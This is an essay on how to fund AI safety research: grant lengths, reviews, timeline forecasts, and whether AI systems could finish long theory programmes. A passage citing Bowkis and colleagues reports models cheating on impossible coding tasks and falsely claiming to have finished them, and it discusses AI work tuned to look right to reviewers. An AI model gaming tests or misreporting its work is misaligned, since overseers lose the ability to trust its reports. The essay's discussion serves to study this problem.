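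Investors with their own money at stake also struggle to predict at the start which investments will succeed. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture capital firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1. About 60 per cent of the investments lost money, and a tenth returned more than five times what the firm put in.

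Coefficient Giving's own review, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022), examined 743 forecasts that its staff had made about grants, such as a 70 per cent chance that a grantee would reach a milestone within a year. The forecasts had a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), of 0.217. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The staff's probabilities were about right on average but did little to distinguish the grants that would reach their goals from those that would not. The staff wrote most forecasts in seconds or minutes and usually scored their own forecasts, which covered all the organisation's causes, so the result is only a loose guide to its judgement on AI safety.

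This strengthens the case against committing ten years of money based on a proposal. If nobody can predict which programmes will succeed, funders have to start some to find out. But it is unclear whether reviewers can judge a programme much better at year two than at year zero, and the value of being able to stop it early depends on that. A funder could test this by renewing a random handful of the programmes its reviewers wanted to stop and checking on them five years later.

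### Researchers who see the review coming

The worked example treats the programme as fixed, but a review at year two may lead researchers to pick smaller problems, as Manso's model predicts. If this reduces the value of a sound programme from $15 million to less than about $10.7 million, the funder loses money on average even if its reviewers never make a mistake. The funder wouldn't notice, because nobody would have proposed the better programme.

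Dewatripont and Maskin reach the same conclusion from the lender's side. In their model, good entrepreneurs choose between a quick project with a moderate profit and a slow one with a high profit, and two outcomes are possible. If all the banks are small, good entrepreneurs expect trouble getting a second loan and choose the quick project, so the difficulty of getting that loan removes good long projects as well as bad ones. If the banks are big, good entrepreneurs choose the slow project, and everybody is better off, even after the losses on poor projects that big banks fail to stop.

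*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) defends the ARPA approach. It accepts that close management takes freedom away from grantees, but argues that programme directors do the exploring instead, by choosing the problem and backing several rival approaches, knowing that some may fail. For this to work, the paper argues, the mission needs quantifiable goals and smaller goals along the way that someone can track. It considers the approach unlikely to suit the NIH BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand a brain. Much of interpretability has the same problem with neural networks, and agent foundations is even further from a measurable target.

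How much a review distorts the choice of project depends on whether the work gives an honest early signal, meaning one that a team on the wrong track would find hard to produce. Safety research varies a good deal in this:

| Work | What a reviewer can check at year two | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Software and datasets | whether they work and who uses them | whether anyone will maintain them |
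| Attacks on existing safeguards | whether the attack succeeds | whether it will matter for later models |
| Theorems | whether the proof is correct | whether the assumptions fit any real AI |
| Explanations of a network's behaviour | whether they predict the effect of changing the network | how much of the network they miss |
| New definitions of agency or good reasoning | which earlier definitions failed, and why | how far off the right one is |

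Working tools give reviewers the best evidence. If 200 researchers use a piece of software every week, the reviewer hardly needs an opinion about it, and the developers have no reason to build something different just for the review. Yearly decisions on such work take little effort and are fairly safe, as long as the funder counts maintenance as a result.

A correct proof is good evidence for a review, but it shows only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. A team can produce correct proofs for years from assumptions that don't describe any machine anyone will build, so a review that counts theorems will favour definitions that are easy to work with over the right ones. Explanations of how networks work are easier to oversell, because a team can present only the examples that fit. A reviewer can guard against that by choosing the test cases.

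Progress on definitions is hard to measure by counting results, because a programme that will never succeed can find counterexamples to its own earlier work as steadily as a sound one. Reviewers therefore have to rely on taste, and funders who reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for many years the main home of agent foundations, reached quite different verdicts.

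## The case for funding what pays off before transformative AI

A reviewer may turn down a theory group whose taste they admire because its work will finish too late. Safety research helps only while people can act on it. Engineers need a way to check what an AI system is aiming at before they release one that could do lasting harm, and a better theory of goals that arrives three years later may be of little use. People who reason like this want money and researchers directed to projects that will produce usable results within two or three years.

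In September 2026, the head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving gave two reasons for spending faster. First, the grantmaker had come to expect transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, the revenue growth of AI companies and personal daily use of AI. Second, Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropic funds, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can spend them well, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years. The second reason would hold even if transformative AI were decades away.

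The same post says that "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines", but that work need not include long-horizon research. A test for dangerous behaviour that is ready next year can be useful whether transformative AI comes in 2028 or 2040, while a ten-year theory programme is worth funding only if transformative AI is at least ten years away. Coefficient Giving does hedge, since only one of its AI teams plans specifically for early arrival, but the large 2026 grants for which it gives a length run for two or three years.

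### How much to discount a six-year programme

The value of a research programme is roughly

*V* = *P* × *B* × *W*

where *P* is the chance that people have the result before transformative AI arrives, *B* is how much good it then does, and *W* is how much work of this kind matters in the futures where it is ready in time. The formula counts a late result as worthless. That is too harsh if AI systems can finish the programme themselves, but it is the assumption that gives the case for quick work its force.

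*P* depends on timelines. In the *Broad Timelines* essay for Forethought, Toby Ord gives transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within three years, about 20 per cent within five, and a median date of 2038. Ord also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median at the time was 2030 for a slightly different milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord breaks Kokotajlo's forecast down by US presidential term, and the terms end at almost the same times as programmes of two, six and ten years begun now. For Ord's own forecast, the table below uses linear interpolation between the three points.

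| Work begun now | Chance of finishing first, Ord | Chance of finishing first, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, to the end of 2028 | about 91% | 72% |
| Six years, to the end of 2032 | about 73% | 37% |
| Ten years, to the end of 2036 | about 56% | 24% |

If timing were all that mattered, a six-year programme would have to do 1.25 times as much good per dollar as a two-year project to be equally worth funding under Ord's forecast, and 1.9 times as much under Kokotajlo's.

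The risk of losing funding belongs in *P* too. A six-year programme on two-year grants needs two renewals, and if each has an 80 per cent chance, the programme has a 36 per cent chance of losing its funding before it finishes. That is a bigger threat than early AI on Ord's forecast, which gives AI a 27 per cent chance of stopping the programme, but a smaller one on Kokotajlo's. A funder who shares Ord's view can therefore do more to help long work finish by promising the renewals than by worrying about timelines.

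*W* mostly favours quick work. If transformative AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each contribution counts for more, and Ord thinks this is sometimes a larger effect than the risk of being late. But quick work also goes stale, because much of it consists of methods for current models. Suppose that work ready for an arrival in 2029–32 matters twice as much as work ready for a later one, and that a two-year project's result loses half its value after 2032. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the two-year project is then worth

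(0.35 × 2) + (0.37 × 0.5) = 0.89

for each unit of payoff, and the six-year programme is worth 0.37. The long programme needs a payoff 2.4 times as large. The same sum gives a very different answer on Ord's forecast:

| What the comparison includes | Payoff a six-year programme needs, relative to a two-year project: Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Timing only | 1.25 times | 1.9 times |
| Timing, and early arrival counts double | 1.5 times | 2.9 times |
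| Both, and the quick result loses half its value after 2032 | 1.0 times | 2.4 times |

The doubling and the halving are invented, but the size of the answers doesn't depend much on them. Even on the figures of a forecaster known for short timelines, a long programme needed to be only two or three times as good. Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its value to early AI, and that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

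That is true, but the funder has to recognise such a project beforehand. A funder who picks a long programme because it looks three times better than a quick one is relying on the kind of estimate that venture capitalists and Coefficient Giving's own staff have made badly. The programmes that look best will include many that the funder has overrated.

Programmes that produce useful results along the way lose less of their value if transformative AI arrives early. On Kokotajlo's forecast, interpretability software used evenly over six years keeps about 65 per cent of its value, while a theory whose only result comes at the end keeps 37 per cent. The prospect of early transformative AI is therefore a much better argument against new agent foundations programmes than against maintaining shared tools.

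### How the forecasts have moved

Forecasts changed sharply in November 2026. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs. They now think that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough at research that a company would prefer it to its entire human research staff. Three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4 per cent.

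The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved the group's median forecasts for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier in April, and the group moved them slightly earlier again in August. Other forecasters have given new figures. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI and Ord's example of long timelines, debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave an estimate in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026).

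| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, July 2026 | transformative AI | median 2038 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | the same | above 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
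| Christiano, November 2026 | superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) has second thoughts about what follows from METR's findings, which Tadepalli had largely endorsed. METR measured progress in automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly accept that this automation may happen soon. They doubt the next step, from a superb AI researcher to a system that beats experts at everything, because skills in other fields may need data that takes time to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that staff overstate how much AI helps them. If AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times faster, a figure Tadepalli had earlier used, the company should prefer firing 98 per cent of its researchers to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade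 for access to frontier AI, the median answer implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

The record of past forecasts partly supports shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 per cent by September. But most of the same forecasters correctly expected little effect on output and employment by now. Ord is forecasting a real-world change, a doubling of the pace of science, so a person could accept all of Todd's findings and move Ord's median only part of the way towards Kokotajlo's.

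Shorter forecasts also strengthen the case for two-year grants less than their supporters might expect. Suppose someone who held Kokotajlo's earlier view now thinks the chance of arrival before 2029 is 60 per cent instead of 28, and reduces all the later chances in proportion. A two-year project then finishes first 40 per cent of the time and a six-year programme 21 per cent. Both are much less likely to finish in time, but the long one still needs about 1.9 times the payoff, as before. The shift favours work that pays off within months. A funder who believes the AI Futures figures should be suspicious even of a 12-month grant starting in January, since it would have a 35 to 65 per cent chance of ending after AI has matched the top experts.

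Those figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, as the AI Futures Project clarified in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). A funder needs the probability with slowdowns included, which must be lower. *W* also differs between futures with and without a slowdown. If governments or companies agreed to a pause, they would presumably want to use the time for research that cannot be hurried, but groups that had closed in 2027 could not do it.

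### Ord's case for a mixed portfolio

Ord was writing about this problem when the dates looked far away. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, started from the observation that people are nearsighted about time. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see which work will help, so an hour of specialised research may be worth more if someone does it later. Against this, Ord set four reasons to act early:

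- Changing course helps more the earlier it happens.
- Skills and better organisation pay off for longer if people acquire them sooner.
- Early work can recruit people or raise money, and so produce more work later.
- Some research has serial depth, meaning that each stage must finish before the next can begin.

At the time, the median expert in one survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Ord concluded that the next decade should go mostly to building capacity and choosing a direction, and that more of the specialised research should come later. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

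Twelve of those years have passed, and most of the reasoning now favours direct work. Nearsightedness is a smaller problem when the systems in question may be only a few years away, and new recruits have less time to be useful. Serial depth is the exception, and it is the consideration most relevant to agent foundations. If a theory has to go through five definitions, each of which fails in a way that suggests the next, hiring five times as many mathematicians in 2030 will not make up for a late start. Ord was least certain of this factor, and noted that examples from business suggested delays of only a couple of years.

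*Broad Timelines* mainly argues against planning around a single date for transformative AI. Ord thinks experts disagree too widely for anyone to be confident about the timing, so governments and the public should do much more to prepare for early arrival. People who already work on AI safety, however, hedge heavily towards early arrival and may even be "actively betting on it coming early". Ord wants their shared portfolio to include slow projects too, such as founding organisations and training students, and addresses this advice to funders, career advisers and movement builders in particular. Ord roughly guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives early.

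The main reason to include such projects is that their value compounds. Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Allan Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance ten years ago, and it now employs hundreds of people. These examples are persuasive, though they are also the ones that succeeded. They fit some long-horizon research better than others. A student who learns interpretability can train more students, and a tool with many users attracts contributors, but an unfinished theory may not grow in value at all until somebody completes it.

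There is a better argument for including agent foundations in the portfolio. Ord points out that the longer transformative AI takes, the less the world will resemble today's. Nine years ago there were no large language models. If the next nine years bring as much change, methods that depend on the details of current systems will lose much of their value. The mathematics of agent foundations should lose less, because it is meant to hold for any capable AI.

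### Where extra effort does the most good

Many people answer Ord by appealing to leverage, the idea that a given effort achieves more if transformative AI comes soon, because the risk is then higher and fewer people are working on it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tests this by comparing how much good extra effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each scenario is.

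For work that reduces the risk of AI taking over, the researchers multiply the reduction in risk by the value of the future it protects. That value varies because people could avoid a takeover and still end up with a bad future, for instance if a handful of individuals seized control. A fast transition in 2027 makes such a coup more likely, and a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence, so the researchers rate the future of the 2035 world highest, at 30 to 50 per cent more valuable than that of the 2027 world. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

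The researchers think that experienced people who can start now probably meet that test, but that funders probably don't, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry. If transformative AI is a year away, the shortage is of people who already know the problem, but a 2035 arrival would leave time to train them and build organisations around them. The researchers also expect resources to grow. The effective altruism community has supplied much of the field's money and staff, and at the 10 to 25 per cent annual growth they cite for it, resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. They therefore suggest that funders concerned with takeover lean towards scenarios closer to 2035. A six-year programme begun now would finish before then, but a ten-year programme would finish just after.

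These estimates are rough. One researcher gave a 57 per cent chance that people with good enough values would hold power in the 2027 world if it had escaped the other disasters, and the other gave 16 per cent. They call several inputs "illegible guesses" and admit that on another day they might have ranked the 2027 world first. Differences in probability can also outweigh differences in leverage. A funder who thinks arrival by 2027 is three times as likely as arrival around 2035 has no reason to change plans for a 50 per cent difference in leverage.

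### If nothing quick can work

One argument for long research does not depend on timelines. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, a 2022 post, argues that a researcher who is convinced that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon, and that no quick approach can reduce the danger, should work on long projects. The researcher will probably never finish them, but a small chance of helping is better than none. In the formula, *B* is zero for every quick project, so any long programme with some chance of finishing is the better choice.

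The post's writer does not believe the premise. A commenter objected that nobody could be confident of it, since people had barely tried the quick approaches. Four years later, people have tried many more, with mixed results. Christiano expects better training methods to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

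On Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, a six-year programme needed about twice the payoff of a two-year project to be an equally good bet. If a researcher thinks quick methods would be less than half as useful as a finished theory when the most capable systems arrive, the theory is the better bet, even on fairly short timelines. Many people in agent foundations seem to believe something like this, because they think methods tuned to today's models will fail on much more capable ones. Their disagreement with those who want quick results is therefore partly about methods as well as dates.

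### Who should plan for which date

Individuals do not need to hedge. Ord told Wiblin that people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and that those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not give it up because AI might arrive first. They may feel foolish if it does, but that would not make the decision wrong. Personal fit can easily outweigh the multipliers above. A mathematician who has spent ten years on definitions of agency would be a beginner at testing language models, and the six-year programme needs only two or three times the payoff.

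Small funders can specialise too. If most funding goes to work expected to produce results by 2028, a funder adding to it has to compete for good proposals, while a patient funder may find strong theory groups that nobody else will support. This works only if funders track each other's grants, because they all read the same forecasts and may otherwise shift in the same direction. A funder that changed its portfolio in April, August and November would have ended up with the same portfolio as every other funder that did so.

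Coefficient Giving has less freedom because it is the largest funder, so a mistake in its portfolio is nearly a mistake in the whole field's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback. One person or organisation can rarely avoid both faults, but a field can if someone in it funds work suited to each plausible date. For the later dates, that means keeping a few theory groups and tool-builders employed through years when the forecasts make them look like a poor use of money.

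## The case that AI systems will finish long programmes

Keeping theory groups employed as a hedge helps only if transformative AI comes late. In the LessWrong post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) gives a reason to keep them even if it comes soon. In the comparisons so far, a result that misses the deadline has no value, but Nesov thinks AI systems may be able to continue the work from where the researchers stopped.

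Once AI systems can do research, people will be able to direct them only towards ideas that people already understand well enough to describe. A research agenda can provide that description even if humans would need decades to finish it. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about which questions matter. Nesov therefore thinks it reasonable to prioritise even subjects with "no hope at all" of practical use for decades, such as agent foundations and decision theory. The case for interpretability and the control of untrusted AI systems depends less on this argument because they may have uses soon.

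In agent foundations, researchers would mostly hand over a record of failed attempts. A successor given six failed definitions of good reasoning, each with its counterexample, can work out a good deal about what a seventh has to do.

### How much a head start is worth

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, replied that short timelines probably cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of ten. Segerie agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would help a future AI researcher more than nothing would, but said that the people writing it could have been testing current models or working on policy. Handing over a mistaken agenda could also entrench the mistake, so Segerie would rather leave AI systems less but better guidance, perhaps on methods and verification. Segerie also suspected that theorists like the argument because it excuses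 what they were doing anyway.

The comparison in the previous section can include the handover. Besides *P*, the chance of finishing in time, it then needs *h*, which is how much the unfinished work raises the chance of a usable result if transformative AI arrives first. The work then pays off with probability

*P* + (1 − *P*)*h*

On Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, *P* is 72, 37 and 24 per cent for work lasting two, six and ten years. If *h* is the same for all of them, and nothing but timing differs, the long programmes need these payoffs to match the two-year project:

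| Value of *h* | Six-year programme | Ten-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (late work is worthless) | 1.9 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.1 (roughly Segerie's view) | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |

With Segerie's figure, the handover hardly changes the case for six-year programmes. If the figure is 0.5 instead, the handover removes most of the penalty for length, even for a programme with a 76 per cent chance of missing the deadline.

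Nobody knows *h*, the difference that the years of human work make, and it is easy to overestimate because AI systems that can finish a theory of agency may also be able to start one. In that case, a six-year head start would save them only a few weeks. Nesov would presumably reply that the head start mainly benefits the people, who need to know what to ask for and whether they have got it.

### Who would direct the AI systems

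Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that AI systems will finish an agenda only if someone sets them to work on it. Jurkovic expected that to be the leadership of an AI company, or AI systems the leadership defers to. On this view, researchers with an unpopular agenda should spend much of their time making it credible, because otherwise their work will probably be wasted. Jurkovic also advised them to build credentials and good relations with the companies, which may want human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents, and to put off engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort. Jurkovic noted that delaying these projects can conflict with building credibility, because a working piece of engineering is often the best way to look credible.

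John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thought Jurkovic was focusing on the wrong people. He argued that no company stays far ahead for long, and that outsiders can use a nearly top model on whatever they like as long as one company keeps selling access. On this view, theorists should spend less effort persuading companies and more learning to use AI systems productively as researchers.

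Two others doubted that outsiders would stay competitive. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to put most of their computing power into their own research once AI could do it, leaving outside alignment programmes unable to keep up with capabilities. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all, which is plausible for theory but less so for experiments on large models. Thane Ruthenis argued that companies might stop selling their best models, for example because criminals could use them for cyberattacks. If progress also sped up, a 90-day delay could leave outsiders as far behind insiders as GPT-2 is behind GPT-4.

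The market has since moved some way towards Ruthenis's prediction. Resolution, the alignment organisation that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, expects some of the strongest models to stay out of general use for significant periods, and expects companies to withhold them from independent groups without good security. A four-person theory group can use public models today, but it can't easily pay for the security that might give it access to the next ones.

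### Resolution's bet

Resolution's founders built it around the idea that AI can do much of the work of alignment theory. It began in June 2026 under the name Sequent, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Geoffrey Irving, until then chief scientist of UK AISI, leads it. Its co-founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. Other co-founders come from Timaeus and from the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. They plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years to work on subjects including learning theory, ways for AI systems to supervise each other, and agent foundations.

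Irving explained the reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Models are best at tasks whose answers are easy to verify, such as proofs, because companies can train them directly on those tasks. Theory could therefore progress faster than experimental alignment research, where someone has to judge what a result means. Irving wants people to spend their time choosing definitions, while models generate conjectures, prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical tests.

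Irving thinks progress could be quick if the mathematics turns out to be shallow. Hardly anyone has tried to model a superintelligent reasoner that is fast but relies on rules of thumb, so a good definition might yield progress in six months or a year. Irving says the situation would be "very rough" if alignment needs decades of deep theory-building. Irving's optimism applies least to agent foundations, where people have been looking for the right definitions for well over a decade.

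Coefficient Giving gave Resolution a base of $108 million, with a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing its automated research needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers and to the shared software that Resolution depends on. Resolution says the funding was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Staged grants usually carry different conditions. ARPA-E's programme directors, for example, could cut a project that missed its milestones. Neither of Resolution's conditions requires a theorem by a certain date, so its researchers have little reason to pick small problems.

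Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, so Resolution adds to the field's dependence on one organisation. It may also take experienced researchers from other groups, and it doesn't plan to hire beginners who need much mentoring. Its founders say this could hurt young researchers, though they think new ideas will be especially valuable if automation works.

The founders are no more certain about the research. They write that all of their bets could fail, and they hope at least one succeeds. Models can't yet match the best human researchers at choosing which theorem to prove or which experiment to run. The founders are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems aren't working against them.

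### What AI has done in mathematics

Resolution's launch post mentions one dramatic result, AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Much bigger results followed on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

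OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which its model Claude settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the counterexample in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

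Tasks like these can occupy a theorist for years, so AI can shorten some parts of a long programme. But people had already stated each of these problems precisely. The computer scientist Subhash Khot formulated the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, so the question was ready when a model capable of proving it appeared, which is how Nesov's handover is meant to work.

More direct support came in October, when an OpenAI system proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the outside experts who assessed the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests. OpenAI should have credited that work, but because the proof relies on it, the proof is also an example of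 an AI system finishing what people had started.

Agent foundations has fewer precisely stated questions. Much of the work is looking for a statement that someone could then prove, and a model's success with Khot's conjecture is weak evidence that it could have proposed the conjecture.

### What AI has done for research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR found nothing that would obviously stop a further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic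 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI could help with definitions. It also measures progress in making AI more capable. If theory speeds up less than capabilities do, a long safety programme ends up worse off than if AI had sped up neither. Suppose a programme needs six more years of work and transformative AI is four years away, both at the present pace. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research, two years remain, and the programme has to run three times as fast to finish in time.

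Irving gives a reason to expect theory to lag. When a company makes a mistake in capabilities research, it gets a weak model, notices the problem and fixes it. A mistake in alignment may show up only after a system has become powerful enough to do lasting harm, so researchers get fewer chances to learn from their errors.

### Work that nobody can easily check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote while still at UK AISI, is one of the more serious arguments against relying on automated alignment research. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, about which experts may reasonably disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one is fuzzy, and people are systematically bad at it. Capabilities researchers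 can train a model, measure it and try again, but alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to study substitutes and guess how far the results apply to the real system.

Training on human approval makes this worse, because AI systems learn to produce work that looks right to the reviewer, and the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some will be errors that no person would make and no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29 per cent of the time. People caught these cases fairly easily, since the tasks were impossible by design.

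People can draw the wrong conclusion from correct papers when they combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next AI system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. In an example with invented numbers, the odds that the system has hidden goals start at even, and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the chance of hidden goals falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rest on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the chance of hidden goals is about 5 per cent, some fifty times higher. AI systems that share training data and weights are especially likely to share assumptions.

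This is a problem mainly for research whose conclusion is a judgement. A computer-checked proof avoids most of it, which is why Resolution favours theory. But Resolution's founders expect their models of AI systems to be highly simplified, so somebody still has to judge whether a theorem about such a model applies to real systems.

### Which parts get shorter

Each round of an agent foundations programme divides into proposing a definition and working out where it fails. AI can already do much of the working out. How much time this saves depends on how long people spend on the proposing. Suppose a programme has to go through five rounds of 14 months, and AI makes the working out 12 times faster:

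| How each round divides | Five rounds now | Five rounds with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months proposing, 12 working out | 70 months | 15 months |
| 7 months each | 70 months | 38 months |
| 10 months proposing, 4 working out | 70 months | 52 months |

In the last row, even instant proofs would leave 50 months of work. Software has the same limit. METR's Thomas Kwa modelled how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, and a commenter discussing the model worked out that if half of a researcher's time goes on necessary work other than coding, instant coding can at most double their output.

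Faster working out may also make it easier to propose definitions. A theorist who can find the flaw in a definition overnight can try 50 bad ones, and needs less judgement in choosing them than one who must spend a year on each. This helps when a counterexample can expose the flaw, but not when a definition is consistent and elegant yet irrelevant to any AI that anyone will build.

The limit may not last. Irving expects models to learn fuzzier skills gradually, because companies are collecting data on more and more kinds of tasks, and he thinks those skills won't lag years behind the verifiable ones.

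AI agents already write and repair code well, so people should need to spend less time maintaining shared interpretability software. Deciding whether an explanation of a network captures the part that matters is harder to delegate to them.

### How long the grant should be

If AI shortens the programme in the middle row from 70 months to 38, the group needs one renewal on two-year grants instead of two. If each renewal has an 80 per cent chance of success, the group's chance of staying funded to the end rises from 64 to 80 per cent. People who expect this much help from AI therefore have less reason to ask for a ten-year commitment.

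Researchers have more reason to ask for freedom within the grant. Nobody can say at the outset which row of the table a programme belongs in, and a plan that sets aside two years for a proof is useless if a model finds the proof in an afternoon. General support suits this uncertainty better than a project grant. So does a budget that can move from salaries to computing, as Resolution's conditional money allows. Funders could also pay for definitions first and leave most of the proofs and code until AI can do them cheaply, which would extend Jurkovic's advice about engineering.

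Reviews get harder because a group can now produce as many correct theorems in a month as it once did in three years, so counting them is hardly useful. Reviewers have to judge whether the assumptions fit real systems, which was always the difficult part. Bowkis and colleagues compare human researchers in the late stages of automation to a funding body that decides which AI projects deserve resources and judges the results. Every research group would then have to choose daily which sound programmes to continue, and the people worth keeping would be those with practice at making that choice.

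The handover also requires those people to still be in their jobs when it happens. A funding gap in the year that AI becomes able to finish a theory could waste much of the previous decade's work. Since nobody knows which year that will be, a funder who accepts Nesov's argument should renew theory groups' grants well before they run out, even if each grant lasts only two or three years.

Grants could also require researchers to keep notes that a successor can use, including notes on failures that never reach a published paper. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would show how useful such notes are. Researchers would give an AI model the documents, meeting notes and code from projects that ended after its training data did, and see how well it continues the work compared with people. If a second copy of the model got only the original question, the difference between the two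 copies' results would be an estimate of *h*.

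## Does longer funding change what scientists do? Evidence from biology

The argument for long grants assumes that researchers with more time use it to attempt harder problems. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from American biomedicine, where two big funders have supported similar scientists on very different terms for decades. NIH mostly pays for projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity that lives off its own endowment, pays for people. It covers a scientist's salary and part of the research budget, leaves the scientist at their university, and encourages them to change direction when an approach fails. Azoulay and colleagues, in their essay on NIH, and the science blog Nintil describe the main differences:

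| | HHMI investigator | NIH R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder judges | the scientist, with a short outline of the research | a detailed proposal for a defined project |
| Length of one award | five years in the 1990s, seven now | about three years in older data, four or five now |
| Chance of renewal | over 80% | 20–30% |
| If renewal fails | two years of money to wind down | the money stops |
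| Money | about $1m a year | about $1.7m in total |

HHMI's first review is also lenient. Reviewers mostly want to see that the scientist has taken on new projects with uncertain payoffs, so an investigator can plan for about ten years, and the median investigator stays for 16 years.

### The Howard Hughes study

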